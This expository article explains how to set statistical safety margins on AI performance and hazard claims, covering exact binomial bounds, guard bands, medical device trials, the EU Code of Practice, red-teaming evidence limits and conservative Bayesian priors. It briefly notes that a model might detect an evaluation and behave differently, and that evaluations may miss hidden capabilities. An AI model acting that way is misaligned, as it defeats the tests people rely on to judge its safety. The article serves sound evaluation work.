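# Setting safety margins for AI performance claims from small, skewed or changing evaluation data

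## What a safety margin on a performance claim is, and what to fix before testing

When a developer tests an AI system, the result describes its performance on the cases that somebody happened to write. A buyer or a regulator wants to know how the system performs over all its intended uses. A safety margin is the difference between the measured value and the more cautious value that the developer claims. For example, a system that passes 47 of 50 tests has a measured success rate of 94%. If the 50 tests are a fair random sample and nothing else has gone wrong, the developer can claim about 85% with 95% confidence, which is a margin of nine percentage points.

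The target quantity is the number the claim is about, such as the failure rate over a stated population of uses. The requirement is the value the system must reach, or stay under, for someone to accept it. Scores are skewed if they have a long tail on one side, for example if most are high and a few are very low. Results are non-stationary if their distribution changes over time, or between testing and use. Small samples, skew and non-stationarity each make a margin harder to set, and AI evaluations often have all three problems.

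### A measured risk of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for such arguments and illustrates statistical reasoning with a newly developed process-analysis system. The system's owner tolerates a risk score of up to 0.25. Testing and field data put the score at 0.18, so the paper concludes that the system is acceptable for deployment.

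The illustration gives no sample size, and whether the claim passes depends on it. Suppose the score is a failure rate from 9 failures in 50 tests, though it could be some other kind of number. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.25 would show 9 or fewer failures in about 16% of such test runs, so the result is not strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.29, which is above the limit, so the claim fails.

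The same measured rate can support the claim if it comes from more tests. With 18 failures in 100 tests, the bound is about 0.26, still slightly too high to support a claim that the true rate is under 0.25. With 27 in 150, it is about 0.24, which is low enough. A developer who can run only 50 tests needs 7 or fewer failures, a measured rate of at most 0.14, to make the same claim.

Lee and colleagues warn that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and stationarity, and one of their templates requires a risk rate to be below its threshold within a confidence interval. Their case study, however, relies on point values. In it, an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic cases, the two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pair 2.8%. They take this as clear evidence that the new arrangement is no worse,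 although the difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than half of one case.

### What a 95% bound guarantees

A one-sided upper confidence bound on the target quantity θ is a number U that the assessor computes from the test results, using a rule that gives U ≥ θ in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true θ. A lower bound L works the same way, with L ≤ θ. The 95% is the confidence level. The bound is one-sided because the dangerous mistake is understating how often a system fails, whereas nobody is harmed directly when a system fails less often than its developer claimed.

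Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a rule is right, and it can fall short of the stated level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with a known true accuracy and counted how often the usual textbook interval contained it. At 100 questions, intervals with a stated level of 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Those intervals are two-sided, but one-sided rules also achieve their stated level only if their assumptions hold.

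The guarantee applies to the rule, not to the system being tested, so it does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of meeting its requirement. Suppose a hundred systems all have a true failure rate just above the required maximum of 0.25. Under the rule of at most 7 failures in 50, about four or five of them will pass even though none meets the requirement. How many accepted systems are bad depends on which systems developers submit, and the bound does not account for that. A bound on an average also does not predict how the system will do on a particular input, or next year.

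A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability for the case at hand. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that represents what was known before the test, and updates it on the results. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that θ is below the 95% upper credible bound. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, 9 failures in 50 give a credible bound of about 0.29, nearly the same as before, and a probability of about 15% that the true rate exceeds 0.25.

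However, the credible bound depends on the prior. Suppose the previous version of the system failed 5 of 100 tests, and the assessor counts those tests in full towards the prior. The credible bound drops to about 0.14 and the claim passes comfortably. But the failure rate was 18% in the new tests and 5% in the old ones, which suggests that the two versions differ. If they do, the old tests should not have counted in full. A credible bound is a reasonable basis for a claim if the prior is written down beforehand and the people who rely on the claim would accept that prior. If they might not, a confidence bound leaves less to argue about.

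### Errors that more tests do not cure

A confidence bound is designed to cover sampling error, which shrinks as tests accumulate, unlike the other two errors that can invalidate a claim.

A bound can fail because its assumptions are wrong. Most simple methods assume that the results are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each result comes from the same distribution and carries no information about the others. Fifty questions about ten documents break this assumption, because a system that misreads a document will probably miss several of its questions. A grader who passes wrong answers causes a different problem, because running more tests then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

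Skewed scores can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. If a system scores 0.95 on 98 of every 100 inputs and 0.1 on the other two, its true average is 0.933. Fifty random tests have a 36% chance of including none of the low-scoring inputs, in which case the assessor sees an average of 0.95 with no spread. A method that bases uncertainty only on the spread of the scores then gives a margin of zero.

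The remaining source of error is change after the test. Users may bring new kinds of input, or the system itself may change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on a third party's language model, which may change without the application's owner having any say. The developer cannot detect these changes from the old results, so they have to add an allowance, a part of the margin that covers an error other than chance in sampling, and justify its size with other evidence.

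### Why the samples are small

Running thousands of tests might avoid most of these problems, but suitable tests are hard to get in such numbers. Older benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, but current models answer many of them easily, and the questions only loosely resemble real work. According to Bowyer and colleagues, evaluators interested in advanced abilities have moved to tasks that need expert authors and careful labels, which are expensive. For example, a data set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million to produce.

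Their survey of benchmark sizes in early 2025 gives an idea of the scale:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 problems |
| LangChain tool use | calling software tools | 20 questions |
| LiveBench | mixed tasks, often renewed | about 55 per task |
| MLE Bench | machine-learning competitions | 75 competitions |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | about 300 problems |
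| SWE Bench Verified | software repair | 500 problems |

Even the larger entries provide fewer items for testing a specific claim. FrontierMath, for example, divides into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A claim about one category has to rest on the problems in that category, because results from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution. A developer's private test set for a single product is likely to be of similar size, because there too somebody who knows the work has to write and check every item.

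### What to fix before the first test

A bound is only as reliable as the plan used to produce it, and published safety cases often leave that plan vague. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of being "no worse than" something frequently lacked a numerical threshold or any account of how well the comparator had been tested. The following need to be written down before anyone sees a result.

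- The population of uses: which inputs, from which users, in what proportions. The description should also pin down the system, including its version, instructions and tools, since a change in any of these gives a different target quantity.

- The scoring rule. IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, shows how much depends on it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, reports a Dutch validation in which the system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The rule must also cover missing results. A 2026 study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, found that every sensitivity and specificity figure fell once it counted the patients without a usable picture.

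- How the test items are drawn from the population, how many there are, and when testing stops. If a developer whose system sits right at the limit may repeat a failed evaluation on fresh items, and each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, three attempts have a 14% chance of producing at least one.

- The direction of caution. A claim about a benefit needs a lower bound and a claim about a hazard needs an upper bound, even if the hazard looks like a good score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document from an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities, puts a system in a higher risk tier once it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Suppose a system solves 20 of 50. The measured 40% is below the tier, but the 95% upper bound is about 53%, so the developer cannot yet claim to be under it.

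- The confidence level. The 9 failures in 50 pass the limit of 0.25 at a level of 80% and fail at 90%. Anyone who picks the level afterwards picks the verdict. A developer who makes several claims at once also needs a stricter level for each.

- The acceptance rule. For a benefit with requirement R, the claim stands only if L ≥ R. For a hazard, it stands only if U ≤ R. The measured value plays no part in the decision except through the bound.

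The acceptance rule of at most 7 failures in 50 is harsh on good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.18 is well inside the limit of 0.25, but it passes only about 30% of the time. The remedy is a larger test. Relaxing the rule after the fact would let more systems that exceed the limit pass, at the expense of the people who depend on the claim.

### Guard bands in measurement standards

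Laboratories that certify thermometers, scales and voltmeters have faced the same problem for decades and have established practices for it. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, requires a decision rule, which is an agreed procedure for deciding from a measured value whether an item meets its specification. The rule must specify how to account for measurement uncertainty. If a laboratory ignores uncertainty, the risk of a wrong decision is uncontrolled, and UKAS calls the decision "worthless".

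The simplest rule, which metrologists call simple acceptance or shared risk, accepts any item whose measured value lies within the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide on uncertainty in such decisions, notes that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for a value very close to the limit. Laboratories therefore combine the rule with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of UKAS's examples, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is less than 2,200 kg, with an uncertainty of at most 100 kg. The decision on the 0.18 risk score used simple acceptance without the cap.

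The stricter rule moves the acceptance limit inward. With an upper limit T, the laboratory accepts only measured values up to A = T − w, and the strip of width w is called the guard band. A common choice is w = 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. According to OIML, this keeps the risk of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3% if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. A guard band is equivalent to a safety margin, because subtracting w from the limit has the same effect as adding w to the measured value.

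The recipe works less well for 50 pass-or-fail tests. The evaluator has to estimate u from the results themselves, as the square root of p(1 − p)/50, where p is the measured failure rate. With a limit of 0.25, a system with 8 failures fails because p + 2u is about 0.26, while one with 7 passes at about 0.24. But a system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.25 shows 7 or fewer failures in 4.5% of samples, about twice the nominal 2.3%. The bell curve fits small counts poorly, and here the error is in the unsafe direction. OIML also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows of. An AI evaluator usually cannot correct for a lenient grader or an unrepresentative set of questions, and so needs the allowances as well.

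Evaluators could borrow two more practices from laboratories. The first is to put the guard band on the other side of the limit when a false accusation is the more serious mistake. In OIML's example of a radar gun with a relative uncertainty of 2%, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100. The second is to allow more than two outcomes, as in UKAS's rule for a pressure limit, under which middling results lead to a retest. Such a rule suits the 0.18 case well, since 9 failures in 50 are compatible with true rates from about 0.10 to 0.29. The data don't settle whether the system is safe, so a second, larger test with its own plan would be the sensible next step.

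### A medical device with a goal set in advance

IDx-DR was also an early AI system that had to meet performance goals fixed before its trial. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The developers locked the system before the study began and had discussed the goals with the FDA, the US medical device regulator. The goals were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears) above 82.5%.

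| | Correct results | Measured rate | 97.5% lower bound | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Specificity meets its goal even when judged by its lower bound. For sensitivity, the measured rate is above the 85% goal but the lower bound is below it. The choice of confidence level does not explain this shortfall, because the same counts give a lower bound of only about 83% at the 95% level. Abràmoff and colleagues nonetheless report that the system exceeded all its goals, and the FDA authorised it partly on these results.

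The trial may still have followed its plan. The paper also reports a worst-case analysis that counts the system as wrong on all 40 patients who lacked a reference diagnosis. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7%, which the paper says would still rule out the inferiority hypotheses set in advance. That is possible only if the formal test used a threshold below 85%. The 85% figure was probably a goal for the measured rate, with a lower minimum for the bound. The trial does not prove that true sensitivity is above 85%.

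The trial also shows how much a change of setting can affect measured sensitivity. An almost identical system had reached 97% on a laboratory data set, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to a more demanding reference standard, which used photographs covering more than twice the area of the retina, and partly to images taken by clinic staff after four hours of training. A confidence bound on the laboratory result would not have accounted for these differences.

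A later retinal device had its criteria written directly in terms of the bound. According to a summary of its 2022 FDA filing by the firm Innolitics, the lower one-sided 97.5% bound had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The device met both criteria with one image per eye. With two images, the specificity bound was only 85.18%, and the filing argued that the shortfall "does not involve any risks". That may well be medically right, since a false alarm here leads to an unneeded referral. But a requirement that can be waived after a miss of about two points does not really work as an acceptance rule, and it would have been better to set the lower requirement at the start.

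### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European regulatory practice now includes safety margins for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, developers who follow the code set acceptance criteria for each large-scale ("systemic") risk and apply them with a safety margin.

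The margin must be appropriate for the risk and must account for the "limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of the risk's sources, the assessments, and the safeguards. The chapter's example for the sources is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment. An evaluation may have failed to draw out all that the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. Users may circumvent the safeguards or switch them off.

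Measure 4.1 doesn't specify a formula, a confidence level or a minimum number of tests. Under Measure 3.4, a risk estimate may be purely qualitative, such as "moderate", and it is hard to see how a developer would subtract a margin from such an estimate. METR's model framework, which follows the chapter closely, repeats the list of factors and also adds no numbers. The firmest obligation is in Measure 7.2, which requires developers to report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

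The list is sensible but limited. Nearly all its examples concern wrong assumptions and later change, the errors that evaluators most often leave out. It covers chance variation in sampling only under the general word "uncertainties". A developer could satisfy the wording with a paragraph of prose, or by reporting a bound, its confidence level and a separate allowance for each listed factor. The second approach would let the AI Office check the arithmetic.

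## Pass or fail results: bounding a success or failure rate

A bound that an outsider can check is easiest to produce when each test either passes or fails. Suppose each of n tests passes with the same probability θ, independently of the others. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k passes is C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. The only unknown is θ, so nobody has to guess how the scores are distributed.

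### Five lower bounds for 47 passes in 50

A system that passes 47 of 50 tests has a measured pass rate p̂ of 94%. If its true rate were only 80%, it would pass 47 or more in about 0.6% of test runs, so 80% is hard to believe. If its true rate were 90%, it would do so in about 25%, so 90% remains quite possible. At a true rate of 85.2%, the probability of passing 47 or more is 5%. This rate is the lower bound given by a method Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than an approximation to them.

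Other methods give different answers from the same data. In the formulas below, z is 1.645, the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time.

| Method | 95% lower bound L | 47 of 50 | Chance of a false pass at L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) | 88.5% | 16% |
| Wilson | [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) | 85.9% | 6.5% |
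| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) | 85.5% | 5.5% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) | 85.2% | 5.0% |
| Hoeffding | p̂ − √(ln 20 / 2n) | 76.7% | 0.1% |

The last column is a check on each method. It gives the chance that a system whose true success rate is just below the bound in that row still scores 47 or more, and so passes a requirement set at that bound. A rule with 95% confidence should keep that chance to at most 5%. The normal approximation allows 16%, about three times as much.

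The normal approximation calculates its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), from the measured rate. Results from a system that passes 94% of the time vary less than results from one that passes 86% of the time, so a score that is high by luck also looks more precise than it is. Wilson's 1927 method avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate θ would have, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The lower bound is the lowest θ for which p̂ is no more than z standard errors above it, found by solving a quadratic equation.

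The flaw is most obvious when a system passes all 50 tests. Because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, the normal margin is too, and the developer would claim a pass rate of 100%. But a system with a true pass rate of 94.2% passes all 50 tests in 5% of runs, so the exact bound is 94.2%. The Bayesian and Wilson bounds are 94.3% and 94.9%.

The Beta distribution in the table describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Each pass adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so 47 passes and 3 failures give Beta(48, 4). The exact bound uses Beta(47, 4), which is the result of starting from a very pessimistic prior, Beta(0, 1), so the two bounds are close and the exact one is lower.

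Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound more than eight percentage points lower than the exact bound because it applies to any scores on a known range, including graded ones. An assessor with pass-or-fail results gains nothing from that generality.

### How the methods did in simulation, and when to prefer the exact bound

Bowyer and colleagues compared most of these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the 80,000 data sets, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. The normal intervals fell short of their stated coverage at every size. Even with 100 questions, their 95% intervals had only the 92.5% coverage mentioned earlier. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level throughout. The exact intervals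 also reached it but were wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same failures in real results from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions and a mathematics competition of 15, where some normal intervals shrank to zero width or extended past 100%. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a line or two of code with standard software, and consider exact intervals too conservative in practice.

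That recommendation suits a researcher who wants accurate error bars, but it needs some adjustment for a safety claim. The main experiment slightly favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the researchers drew accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide at small sample sizes, which errs on the safe side. More importantly, the headline coverage averages over all accuracies and over errors in both directions. Developers mostly make claims about systems with high pass rates, where the normal method's errors are mostly unsafe. With 100 tests of a system whose true rate is 95%, the normal one-sided lower bound is too high about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

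Wilson's bound has a milder form of the same problem. After 50 tests with no failures, the bound on the success rate is 94.9%, but a system just below that rate has a 7% chance of passing all 50. After 10 tests with no failures, the bound is 78.7%, and a system just below it has a 9% chance of passing all 10. The exact bound for 10 such tests is 74.1%, which keeps that chance at the intended 5%. Wilson's method therefore falls short of its stated confidence level for small test runs with no failures, which developers like to cite as evidence of safety.

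The exact bound has coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and every number of tests. With 47 successes in 50 tests, it is 0.7 percentage points lower than Wilson's bound. That difference is small enough to make the exact bound the better default when a shortfall in coverage would put other people at risk. Wilson's bound is adequate for choosing between two prototypes.

### An upper bound for a hazard

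For a hazard, the relevant bound is above the measured rate. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, a measured rate of 30%. The upper bound is about 61%, the success rate at which 3 or fewer completions in 10 attempts would have a probability of 5%.

The lower bound from the same ten attempts is about 9%. A developer who treated the attack as an ordinary skill would report this bound as a cautious estimate of the model's ability, and would understate the danger by a factor of up to seven. With so few attempts, the choice of method also matters. The normal approximation gives an upper bound of 54%, and Wilson's method gives 56%.

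The rate also applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. At a 61% success rate, the chance is 99%. If a developer's requirement concerns what an attacker can achieve over a week, the target quantity should specify the number of attempts.

### When every test passes

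If a system passes all n tests, the exact bound has a simple form. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean tests that a claim needs:

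| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| at most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Even one failure raises the number of tests required by more than half, from 299 to 473. A developer who plans 299 tests and, if one fails, continues to 473 gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1% passes under this combined rule about 7.6% of the time, although each step on its own keeps that chance to 5%.

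A clean record can also support very different claims depending on how people will use the system. Evaluators often split a dangerous task into milestones and run the AI agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what a clean record on such tests implies about many attempts at the whole task. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the aim is to show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task.

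With no successes in 40 runs, the success rate at every milestone could still be about 8.8%, since 0.912^40 is 0.025. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that from any given starting point is about 0.006%. The claim then holds for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the claim holds for just 10 attempts. The same evaluation therefore supports limits that differ by a factor of nearly 17, and a report of "no successes in 40 runs" doesn't show which limit applies unless it also states what a failure erases.

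The result also assumes that the agent never does better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests cannot check this. It is also not enough for the assumption to hold on average, because if the agent has a hidden trait that makes every attempt in a campaign succeed, its chance of finishing the task may be far higher than the milestone rates suggest.

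### Planning the number of tests

The power of the test is the chance that a system with a given true rate passes. Planners usually aim to give good systems an 80% chance of passing.

Suppose the requirement is a pass rate of at least 90% and the developer believes the true rate is 95%. With 50 tests, the exact bound reaches 90% only if the system passes 49 or 50 of them, so the result of 47 in 50 would fall short. A system with a true rate of 95% has only a 28% chance of passing that many, so a good system would probably fail a 50-test evaluation.

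An approximate formula for the number of tests is

n ≈ [(1.645√(R(1 − R)) + 0.842√(θ(1 − θ))) / (θ − R)]²

where R is the requirement, θ is the rate the developer expects, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. For 90% and 95% it gives about 183. A direct search with binomial probabilities finds a slightly smaller plan: run 179 tests and accept the system if at most 11 fail. A system at exactly 90% passes 4.9% of the time under this plan, and one at 95% passes 81% of the time.

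The difference θ − R appears squared in the denominator, so a narrow gap requires many more tests. If the true rate is 92.5% instead of 95%, the developer needs about 820 tests. Improving the system may take less effort than proving that it is slightly better than required.

Comparing two systems takes even more tests, because both results vary by chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, estimates that showing a drop in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. By contrast, 299 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to bound one model's rate below 1%. A developer who only needs to show that a new version is acceptable should avoid claiming that it is better than the old one.

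Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are planned this way less often than they should be. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test of whether the true success rate is below a threshold, given k successes in n trials. They provide exact tests and power curves. Applying these methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

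To reduce the number of trials, they also propose the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. In the example above, the evaluator compares a true pass rate of 95% with one of 90%. Each pass adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, to a running score, and each failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693. The system passes if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), about 2.77, and fails if it drops to ln(0.20/0.95), about −1.56. These limits keep the chance of passing a system with a true rate of 90% to roughly 5%, and the chance of failing one with a true rate of 95% to roughly 20%.

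A system with no failures passes after 52 tests, and each failure requires about 13 more passes. If the true rate is 95%, the evaluator needs about 115 tests on average, compared with 179 under the fixed plan. That reduction of a little over a third is consistent with the reduction of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report when the capability is truly absent. An unlucky run can exceed 179 tests, so the developer needs to allow for more. The plan has to include the stopping rule, because checking an ordinary bound after every test would produce far too many false passes.

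Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adjust for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the claims. With ten capabilities and a total error of 5%, each claim gets 0.5%, and the number of clean tests needed for a 1% threshold rises from 299 to 528. Without the adjustment, a developer who makes a separate claim about each of ten capabilities, all exactly at the threshold, has up to a 40% chance of making at least one false claim. No adjustment is needed if the developer makes only one claim, that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds, and makes it only when all ten tests come out clean. If any capability is in fact above its threshold, the developer can make this false claim only if that capability's test still comes out clean, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

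### What clean results cannot show about rare harms

The zero-failure table suggests a limit on what testing can show, because a developer needs about three million tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Kaur makes this limit precise for red-teaming, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between two hypotheses within a given budget.

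In the main case, the hypotheses are that a model's harm rate is p and that it is some fraction r of p, for example half. If n tests all come out clean, the odds of the worse hypothesis change by the factor

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and the assessor initially considers them equally likely. A clean run gives Λ = 0.77, which reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on the same prompts gives Λ of about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate.

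How small the factor should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of the worse hypothesis are O, then a clean result justifies release when Λ is at most 1/(L × O). A regulator with even prior odds and L = 100 needs a factor of at most 0.01. This takes 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

With any fixed test budget, some harms are so rare that even a test run with no harms cannot reduce the odds by the chosen factor. With 100,000 tests and the very modest target of halving the odds, the limit is a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that for harms below the limit, developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare.

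This conclusion assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed and that the tests are roughly independent. A stricter rule that also counts borderline outputs would produce a higher harm rate, perhaps high enough to measure, but the claim would then cover borderline outputs too. Prompts that a program generates from a few templates are far from independent, so although automated prompting could produce many more than 100,000 prompts, the effective number of tests would be smaller than the number of prompts.

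At a harm rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output in the same number of prompts. Both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. The comparison therefore gives no reason to discount a failure. If the claim is that the model never produces some output, one reproducible example refutes it, no matter how many other tests are clean.

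Improving a test can provide more evidence than running it more times. In a red-teaming campaign, an expert adapts each attempt to the previous replies. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean results to match it. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative. To measure the 90%, evaluators would have to run the campaign against a model known to have the capability, and few publish such a result. The figure would also be too optimistic if the model being tested detects the evaluation and behaves differently.

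A campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Confusion about what counts as a trial is common. As Kaur notes, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the per-response rate, which can't be calculated from the published count.

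### Using earlier knowledge without flattering the system

If tests cannot provide enough evidence on their own, an assessor can add what they already know by using a Bayesian prior. Suppose the assessor chooses the prior Beta(19, 1) for the system with 47 passes in 50. This prior has a mean of 95% and roughly the weight of 20 earlier tests. The posterior is Beta(66, 4). The prior alone raises the lower bound from 85.5% to 89.1%, which reduces the margin from 8.5 points to 4.9.

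That is reasonable if the assessor has good evidence for exactly this prior, but usually they don't. An engineer may be able to justify being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some value, but not a full curve that assigns a probability to every possible rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that choosing a curve for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures.

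They use conservative Bayesian inference instead, an approach that Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test results are in. If even that confidence is high enough, the assessor can accept the system without having to justify the rest of the prior.

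In the simplest case, the assessor believes with probability c that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n tests without a failure, the worst prior has only two points. It places probability c at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − c just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The confidence in the claim is then at least

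c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers, the conservative method requires 69 million miles. If the assessor starts out 10% sure, it requires 476 million, more than with no prior.

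The same formula works for small evaluations. To claim a failure rate of at most 5%, given a goal of 1%, a developer needs 19 tests without a failure if the prior confidence is 90%, 72 if it is 50%, and 125 if it is 10%. The zero-failure rule requires 59. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but a decision-maker may have to choose between them. Because the prior confidence has a large effect, it needs separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars this evidence could come from simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a machine-learning component correct. A developer whose system is one large model without such a mechanism will struggle to defend a prior confidence of 90%.

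The method can give very pessimistic answers once a test fails. With the 47 passes in 50, an assessor might be 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 5%, be certain that it is at least 1%, and want to claim that it is at most 15%. The worst prior that fits these beliefs puts the favourable 50% at a failure rate of 1%, where three failures in 50 are very unlikely. The results therefore make a low failure rate less probable, and confidence in the claim falls to about 28%, compared with more than 95% under the uniform prior. These beliefs are too vague for the conservative answer to be useful, and the assessor needs to say more about where the rate is likely to lie.

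Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor assign probabilities to any number of ranges of the failure rate. They then calculate the lowest possible probability, given those assignments, that the software will handle its next m uses without failing. As the ranges become narrower, this lower bound approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of results and statistical model. The worst prior for a claim about the failure rate differs from the worst prior for a claim about the next thousand uses, so an assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim.

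Researchers have extended the approach to cover doubts about the tests themselves. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets a sceptical assessor state how confident they are that successive results are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, and derives the worst case from those judgements. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with uncertainty about which type of failure occurred. If two failures could each be of either type, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible split and uses the lowest.

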